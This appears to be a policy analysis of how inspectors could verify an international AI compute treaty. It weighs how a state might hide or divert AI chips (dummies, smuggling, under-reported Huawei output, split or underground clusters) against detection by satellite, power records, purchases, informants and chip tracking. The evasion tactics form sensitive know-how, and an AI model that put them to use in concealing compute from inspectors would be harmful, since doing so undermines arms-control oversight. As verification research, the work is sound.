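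A state could hide a swap among routine repairs. If 5% of the chips at a million-chip site failed each year, about 1,000 a week would leave for legitimate reasons. Removing 10,000 more over a year would increase that traffic by only 20%. Inspectors would need to track each outgoing chip by serial number until it came back or they saw it destroyed.

Data centres already use security cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site, like the IAEA's, as a supplement to stronger methods. Remote video is less trustworthy. Avellar warns that operators could stage it or use AI to generate a false feed.

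Camera monitoring works much better against dummies and replicas than against modified chips. A cheater who exploits a software weakness need not move hardware or open a server, and a chip altered at the factory arrives already modified. Cameras also need a reliable first inventory, because they cannot record a swap made before they were installed. In a hypothetical verification system, Baker counts at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips but only three against tampering: inspections, cameras and human sources.

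### False alarms and the single bad chip

Some chips will fail inspection even when nobody has cheated. Chips break, labels wear off, repair crews forget to record replacements, and tests sometimes give the wrong result. If one chip in 1,000 fails for these reasons, inspectors who check 300 chips at a site with no cheating have a 26% chance of finding at least one failure.

A single failed test is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 5% chance that 1% of a site's chips have been replaced or modified, and their test never misses such a chip. One or more failures should raise their estimate to only about 16%. If they repeat the check with an independent test that cuts false alarms to one in 100,000, a confirmed failure should raise it to about 94%.

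A dead chip is normal, but an empty shell with a registered serial number has few innocent explanations. Even so, a thief on the staff or a dishonest supplier could have put it there without the state's knowledge. Baker suggests security requirements throughout the supply chain to make undetected theft harder, which would also make it easier to identify who was responsible.

Inspectors who confirm one fake chip still know little about the scale of the cheating. If one of 300 sampled chips is bad, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad chips runs from about 0.008% to 1.8%. In a stock of a million, that is between 80 and 18,000 chips, which could mean a small theft or a major diversion. Checking another 3,000 chips would help to show which, since it would turn up about 30 bad chips if the true share were 1%, and probably none if it were 0.01%.

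Baker and colleagues propose a similar escalation for ambiguous findings in general. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then sample more heavily at the suspect site, then demand more intrusive access. The IAEA does something comparable when it makes a nuclear facility redo its physical inventory. Redoing the inventory is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

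## How a state could obtain and run undeclared chips

Checks on declared chips cannot find undeclared ones. To run an undeclared cluster, a state needs undeclared chips and a place to power and cool them. The chips are the bigger expense, and how a state can get them depends on whether it imports its chips or makes them.

| Source of chips | State that imports its chips | State that makes its chips |
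|---|---|---|
| Unreported old stock | Open, but foreign sellers' records may expose it | Open, and harder to check because the state controls the production records |
| Diversion in trade or transit | Open | Open, for foreign chips and for parts such as memory |
| Under-reported output at a known factory | Closed unless the exporting state helps | Open, as far as the supply of parts allows |
| Secret factory | Closed | Not practical at present |

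Few states have the options in the right-hand column. The United States designs most of the leading chips, but Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, so an American government that wanted to hide part of that output would need help from a foreign company. China both imports and makes chips, so it could in principle combine several sources.

### Old stock

Millions of AI chips will already be in use when a treaty begins. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect states to declare most of them on joining, leaving inspectors to look for the rest. They use data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide (78%) to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

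Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. No single state could realistically collect every missing chip in the world, and a million H100s would need about 1,000 MW, the output of a large nuclear reactor. But the limit could also be too low, because some chips with known owners may be in unknown locations. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

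A state would risk detection if it left legally imported chips out of its declaration, because the seller could show inspectors the invoices. Smuggled chips are safer to omit because the manufacturer's records name a different buyer, usually in another country. Inspectors looking for undeclared domestic chips would depend on the state's own production records and whatever foreign suppliers could tell them about parts.

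A state could submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. If dozens of unofficial dealers have sold smuggled chips to private companies, the government may not know where all of them are. A state that was hiding chips could give the same explanation, and inspectors who found 500 unregistered chips in the first year would struggle to tell an oversight from a hidden reserve.

### Diversion and the evidence from smuggling

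The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how many chips a determined buyer can divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

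Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China both where chips leave the lawful supply chain and where they reach users.

To estimate diversion, it compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which together involve almost 300,000 H100e. It reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for unreported smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

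For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sold. Journalists' counts suggested 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed a dealer usually sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It guessed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through dealers, and raised the total to include the rest. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

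The detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, matters most to the diversion estimate. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a note to the same report gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. To see what the difference does, suppose that 130,000 H100e of the reported diversion really happened:

- At a detection rate of 10%, the true total would be 1.3 million.
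- At 25%, it would be 520,000.
- At 60%, it would be about 217,000.
- At 80%, it would be about 163,000.

The inconsistency therefore affects the bottom of the range much more than the middle or the top. Nobody has measured the detection rate, which is a more serious problem. Epoch AI based its guess partly on its estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, though those chips will already have arrived.

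Epoch AI's final figure combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments list specific quantities. The combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate alone, which is justified only if the two go wrong for different reasons, but some of the same reported deals appear in the evidence for both. I am more confident that the smuggled total reached hundreds of thousands of H100e than that it stayed below 1.6 million.

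Trade statistics offer a partial check. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e at about $17,700 each, the price implied by the largest case in Epoch AI's list. However, two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording a shipment's origin, and not every server contains AI chips.

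CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave an earlier, lower estimate that covered only 2024. It put the number of smuggled chips that year at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and front cloud companies that order directly from manufacturers or server builders and re-export some of the chips. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips. Its total is much larger mainly because it includes 2025, when by its estimate smugglers moved 280,000 chips, about half of them from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

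Individual shipments are easier to document but add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and considers this almost certainly an understatement. Customs officers stop some shipments, including $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

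The United States also tightened its controls on 16 November 2026, when it issued new licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as reported in WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The list does not include Vietnam or India, which were on the routes C4ADS traced.

### What smuggling implies for a treaty

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in the equivalent of 10,000 H100s about every eight days in 2025. A state would need only a fraction of this trade to fill a hidden site.

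Diversion should be harder under a treaty than it is now. Today's controls depend heavily on one government, whose export enforcement agency had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS. Selling banned chips is also legal inside China. A treaty would give inspectors a register of new chips and rights of access in the destination country. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every chip from the factory to a monitored building would be technically enough to keep new chips under control. They add that stealing chips in transit gets easier as the number a cheater needs falls.

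Today's chip smugglers are mostly private companies seeking a profit. A government could pay more, wait longer and tell its own customs officers not to inspect the shipments. It could also divert chips from its own declared sites, but it would then have to explain the missing chips or replace them with dummies.

A state could also rent chips abroad, which the smuggling estimates leave out. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Chips rented in another treaty member's declared data centre would be open to inspection, but chips rented in a country outside the treaty would not, so the value of this option depends on how many countries with large data centres join.

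Legal sales could reduce demand for smuggled chips, but so far they have been small. The US government began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

### Under-reported production

A state with its own chip industry could declare a factory but underreport its output. China, for example, could hide some of the AI chips made for Huawei, its leading designer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

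To hide 10,000 H100e, Huawei would have to omit from its records about 17,000 average Ascend chips, or 1.1% of a year's output. Inspectors would need very accurate accounts to notice. Detection would matter more as output grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100e, so omitting 1% would hide 120,000 to 180,000 H100e.

High-bandwidth memory currently limits this output. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of the foreign-made memory before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that reserve to run out in 2026. Its estimate for the year's 1.5 million Ascends divides them by memory supply:

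| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Recent reports suggest that even this supply is uncertain. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of an advanced type called HBM3E. Just over 20% of the chips it makes are usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), a Russian-language article relaying an October Reuters report. Downing (2026), in *China's memory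 giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may therefore be too high.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory helps inspectors, who could compare the memory entering a chip factory with the chips leaving it. This check would miss chips that use ordinary memory. Those make up half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, although Huawei designed them for one stage of answering users' prompts rather than for training. The check would also miss memory from an unknown source, and Downing notes that Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory without naming a supplier.

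Low yields also make the accounts less reliable. If a memory factory reported that 20% of its chips worked when the true figure was 21%, it would have 5% more working chips than its records showed. The same one-point error at a factory with a 90% yield would hide only about 1%. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by counting rejected parts and witnessing their destruction.

### Secret factories

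A secret factory would avoid these accounts entirely, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible for frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect it to remain so in the coming years. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits.

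China's experience shows that a state can do without some of this equipment. Its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's processors with older printing machines, which requires more steps. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at a process roughly equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC struggles even while working openly, with all the engineers and machines it can get, so a second plant working in secret would do worse.

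If a treaty permitted less compute, simpler chips would be useful to a cheater, and simpler factories could make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, a chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### What a hidden site would cost

A site with 10,000 H100e would match the smallest serious violation in Baker's 2023 paper. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would need about 10 MW of power and 2,000 square metres of floor space.

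In several cases on Epoch AI's list, H100s in servers originally cost about $25,000 per chip. Resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times as high, according to the report. The most detailed cases fit that range. For example, one broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. The table's costs for the building, electricity and staff are assumptions based on ordinary commercial data centres.

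| Item | Basis | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in servers | 10,000 H100s at $37,500 to $50,000 | $375m–$500m |
| Building, cooling and network | 10 MW at $12m per MW | $120m |
| Electricity | 10 MW at $80 per MWh | $14m |
| Staff | 50 people at $200,000 a year | $20m |
| **Total** | | **$529m–$654m** |

That comes to between $53,000 and $65,000 per chip. The chips account for more than 70% of the total, so errors in the other rows matter less. Doubling the staff would add only 3% or 4%. Concealment could add more, for example if the state built underground or generated its own electricity.

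Newer chips would be cheaper per unit of compute. At $17,700 per H100e before the markup, the same capacity would cost $266 million to $355 million with the markup, and the total would fall to between $420 million and $510 million. Newer chips would probably need less power too. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest alleged case would have required more than 100 MW, or a little over 7 MW per 10,000 H100e.

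Using Chinese chips would not obviously save a state money. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip, which has roughly half the arithmetic performance of an H100. Matching 10,000 H100s would therefore take about 20,000 of these chips and cost about $400 million, though a state might get them from its own industry for less than the market price.

A state's cheapest option is to use chips it already has. A hidden site filled with unreported old stock would require about $154 million of new spending, or $15,400 per chip. A state that moved declared chips there would also need dummies to replace them, at about $520 each on the earlier assumptions, and could no longer use the chips for legitimate work. None of these sums would deter a large government. The supply of chips and the need to keep people quiet are more likely to limit a hidden site.

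### One large site, many small ones or part of a data centre

The size of the cluster a state would need depends on what the treaty forbids. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling for training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 1,000 would take a month. But two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10²⁷, which 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach. Reaching it in one year would take about 80,000 H100s.

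A single large site is best for training because short, fast cables can connect the chips and one team can run everything. But one discovery would end the whole project, and although a 10 MW site fits in a small building, it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but that a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

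If a state split 10,000 H100e evenly across ten sites, each would need only about 1 MW, and its cooling units would resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A site of 100 H100e would fit in a 12-metre container. Splitting chips across sites works well for running finished models, since each site can serve its own users. Training one model across several sites is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results over slower links, although methods that need less data exchange are improving.

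Splitting undeclared chips across several sites reduces how many the state loses when inspectors find a site, but it can raise the chance that they find one. Suppose a state could hide 10,000 chips at one large site with a 20% chance of discovery in a year, or divide them equally among ten small sites, each with an independent 5% chance. It would lose an average of 2,000 chips with one site and 500 with ten, but with ten it would have about a 40% chance of being caught at least once. If one discovery is enough to bring sanctions or end the treaty, the large site may be safer. Ten sites also need more guards, technicians and suppliers, and a single person who knows about several of them could expose them all.

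A state could also put the chips in part of an ordinary data centre, which already has power, cooling, security staff and regular deliveries of servers. A 10 MW cluster would use a tenth of a 100 MW site's power. The state would avoid most of the $120 million cost of a new building and could start sooner. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes two Chinese companies installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The companies were evading export controls rather than a treaty, but the case suggests that an existing data centre is a natural place for chips of doubtful origin.

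The disadvantage of hiding chips in an existing data centre is that more outsiders have access. Landlords, other tenants and maintenance crews may notice new racks, and inspectors will visit any site that also holds declared chips. A treaty could deter this by opening all large data centres to inspection, whether or not they declare AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit that many. But the equivalent of 100 H100s needs only 0.1 MW, and the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size.

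## How an undeclared cluster would be found

A state that runs 10,000 H100e in secret has to supply the site with about 10 MW of electricity, get rid of the same amount of heat, buy specialised equipment and employ people who know what is in the building. Any of these can reveal the site, and so can a gap in the records of who owns which chips. Each of these signs is weaker when the site is smaller or its owner works harder to hide it.

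### Cooling equipment seen from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment sits outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls this equipment a key reason large AI data centres can be found. Epoch AI measures a site's chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial pictures, estimates the site's power from them, and compares the result with permits and company statements.

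The estimates are rough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, whose expected capacity was 300 MW. That would be accurate enough for inspectors who only want to know whether a large undeclared site exists.

Finding a site is harder than measuring one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look like generic buildings. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, some designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and clouds can block the view. Epoch AI searches for sites using news, rumours and existing databases, but it warns, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some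 sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources. It adds that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Satellites are more useful while a site is under construction. Pictures taken months apart show workers clearing the ground, laying foundations, putting up steel and installing cooling equipment. The foundations can also show how many rows of racks the owner plans. At a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, pictures from April 2025 contradicted the developer's announcement that month that the steel structures were complete. Old pictures stay in archives, so analysts could also look back at construction that finished before a treaty began. They would learn much less if a state put its chips in an existing factory.

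Infrared cameras might help find clusters in buildings that look ordinary. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask, though they note that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. But many factories are hot too, so a warm roof is only a reason to look more closely.

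*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme form of concealment, a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. Once the cluster was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect it or its heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the sound of its transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.

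Building and maintaining an undersea cluster would be conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the cluster would need. The hardware used in large training runs also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely build underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where repairs are easier and deliveries attract less attention.

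### How small a site can be before satellites miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect unconcealed sites only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they normally serve buildings much larger than a cluster of this size needs. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building therefore looks unusual.

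The table gives their ratings for sites that are not concealed.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Satellite pictures | Aerial pictures | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Work | Work | Work in part |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Fail | Work in part | Work in part |
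| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If the state conceals the site, all three methods only partly work at 100,000 H100e and fail at the smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They say the effect of concealment is under-investigated, so that range is very uncertain.

The 10 MW limit depends heavily on a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail.

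Koopmanschap and Barten warn against reading too much into this one study. It shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The result could also be too optimistic for a treaty, because Clymer could measure the program's success only on known data centres, and a state hiding a site would try to make it look different from these.

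False alarms would also slow the search. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and a program wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Inspectors would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms along with any real hidden site. They could not visit them all quickly, so they would need another signal to shorten the list.

More efficient chips will make these limits less useful over time, because satellites detect cooling equipment and cannot count chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 41,000 in three years. Finding every cluster of 10,000 H100e would then require detecting sites of about 2.4 MW, smaller than the largest one that Clymer's program missed.

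### Steady power draw

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity during the day than at night, while a busy AI cluster draws nearly the same amount around the clock. An electricity company would notice a new 10 MW customer with this pattern. A foreign government could obtain the company's records through a treaty or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, through espionage.

Such records cannot identify AI chips, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the similar facilities also include large hospitals, cold stores and supermarkets. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to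 help much in a search for secret data centres.

A state can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Off-grid power keeps the site out of the electricity company's records but may leave other evidence. Gas turbines, for example, have exhaust stacks that are visible from above. In 2025, aerial pictures of xAI's Colossus site showed 35 turbines, while the company's permits covered 15.

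Power records are most useful in combination with satellite pictures. If only 5% of the 1,000 innocent buildings in the earlier example have a flat power demand that their declared business does not explain, checking the records would cut the list to 50. Inspectors could plausibly visit that many. They might also put sensors nearby to detect noise or vibrations from cooling equipment, including at underground sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country, and note that damping the vibrations could defeat them.

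### Purchases of data-centre parts

AI clusters need many specialised parts besides chips. One reference design for 8,192 GPUs uses 292 network switches, according to Teague and colleagues. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors search data-centre suppliers' public statements and private records for signs of hidden sites. If a company with no declared data centre ordered several hundred switches of this type, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

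Customs and bank records could also reveal purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for imports far above what a region's declared sites need, and requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. They cite a US case in which a bank's report of suspicious activity helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But buyers can use shell companies, and a state that makes its own chips needs fewer imports. A government may also control the customs service and banks that would have to report its purchases.

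A state could hide such purchases among those for its declared sites. If it had a million declared chips, the same design would need about 36,000 switches. The 360 or so for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would add only 1%, which the state could pass off as spares. This signal is strongest in countries with little declared AI compute, where a large order stands out.

Purchase records are weak evidence when the hidden cluster is inside a declared data centre, since the data centre has a legitimate use for the same parts. Baker and colleagues suggest copying IAEA inspectors, who compare a nuclear facility with its design and visit during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms.

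### Informants and intelligence

Technicians, guards, suppliers, neighbours and the researchers who use the chips could report a site even if it has no visible cooling towers or unusual power bill. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, financial rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The model for the rewards is a US programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

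Those informants mostly reported on companies in a country whose government wanted the information. Someone reporting a violation of an AI treaty would often be informing on their own government, which could imprison them or cut off their contact with foreigners. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff can speak to inspectors without having to seek them out. But inspectors can interview only people they know about, and a state could keep the staff of a hidden site off any list. It could also limit leaks by employing few people and telling each of them little.

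Intelligence agencies can look for the people behind an undeclared cluster instead of the building. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for agencies to watch for unexplained job changes or disappearances. Agencies could also intercept communications, trace payments for chip rentals, or run sting operations against chip owners willing to supply a covert project. Intercepting a training cluster's data traffic is less promising because most of it never leaves the building.

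Monitoring researchers may become less effective. Scher expects AI systems to do much or all AI research in the future, so a covert project might need few human experts. It would still need technicians to install and repair the hardware.

Human sources may be the only way to find the smallest clusters. Scher cites research showing that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100e to develop, and he considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Such a cluster would be within the 16 H100e limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so only the research would violate the treaty.

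A tip usually needs confirmation, as it does in nuclear inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of any facility in a member state, which the state cannot refuse. Scher recommends this provision as a precedent but notes that no member has ever used it. An AI treaty could have the same problem if governments were reluctant to accuse each other based on one informant's tip.

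### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret data centres, because they expect the search to miss too much. As methods for training across several sites improve, a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would need only about 6 MW, below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it.

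They add that buildings are a poor proxy for what a treaty regulates. In 2024, more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who checked every large data centre would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, some of which run classified government networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. If inspectors record every chip there and track it to a monitored site, they do not need to recognise a hidden building from the air.

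This reasoning is convincing for new chips but weaker for the millions that companies made before anyone was tracking them, some of which have since been smuggled. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that no central record of these older chips exists and that the first inventory may be quite difficult.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects inspectors to miss fewer existing chips than the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. The group has proposed an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group estimates the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by checking customer records and spotting giant data centres. If that rate applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, about 300,000 would remain unfound.

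A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total were 20 million H100e, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains, so these numbers are best read as informed guesses.

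If records show that a company bought 5,000 chips and inspectors can find only 4,000, the rest may be in a hidden cluster, a scrapyard or a warehouse that someone forgot to list. Inspectors would not know which, but they would have a company name, a date and a delivery address, which is much more information than a satellite picture of a plain building provides.

Building searches and chip tracking are therefore useful for different chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty keeps all new chips under control, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty begins. After that, a hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail. However, better algorithms may reduce the compute a violation requires, so a stock too small to matter at first could become dangerous later. Scher and Thiergart also want to keep watching buildings, and think this may work if the clusters that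 matter have more than 50,000 chips.

### Clusters spread over many small sites

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how a cluster split into many small parts could undermine the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI. The treaty forbids unregistered groups of chips that work together over a network and total more than 16 H100e. But an evader could split thousands of GPUs into groups that are each under the limit and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was connected to any others.

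MIRI built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model, extrapolating from smaller published experiments. It then proposed also requiring registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By MIRI's estimate, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the evader to use five times as many groups. No one has tested a network this large, so the estimate depends on the extrapolation being right.

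MIRI's main reply to the threat is that technicians might reveal the network. A network of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment. The formula for random chip checks also applies to people. If each of *n* people who know enough to expose a project has an independent chance *q* of doing so in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

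The table assumes that *q* is one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. The staff numbers are also assumptions.

| Arrangement | People who know enough | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 50 | 5% |
| 20 sites with 30 people each | 600 | 45% |
| Tens of thousands of tiny sites | 5,000 | 99% |

The exact percentages mean little, because nobody knows *q*, which would vary with the rewards for informants and the penalties for getting caught. The state could also lower *n* by telling technicians they were servicing an ordinary business computer. Still, MIRI's argument is strong for a network of tens of thousands of sites, where there would be a serious risk of someone informing even if the staff were very loyal.

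Detection is weaker against 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Satellites can't reliably detect sites this small, and there are few enough of them for a government to staff with people it has vetted. Inspectors would have some extra chances, because neighbours could notice the additional deliveries and buildings. The sites must also exchange data over outside links, whereas a single training cluster can keep nearly all its traffic indoors. MIRI expects an evader to disguise this traffic, but thinks inspecting one site might reveal evidence leading to the rest.

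### How the chance of discovery adds up

Several weak signals can together give a substantial chance of discovery. Suppose that in a given year satellites have a 10% chance of revealing a hidden site, power and purchase records 5%, and human sources 12%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the site is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.88), or about 25%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often intelligence agencies find hidden AI clusters.

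If an undeclared site has a constant yearly chance *p* of being discovered, it stays hidden for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If *p* is 25%, the chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.75³, or about 42%.

| Chance of discovery each year | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years | Survives 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

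How much this deters a state depends on how long the violation takes. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about three days to reach the 10²⁴-operation ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the chance of discovery is 25% a year, it is only about 0.2% over those three days, so inspectors would have to find the site before it started work. The same cluster would need almost eight years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, and would have only about a 10% chance of staying undiscovered that long.

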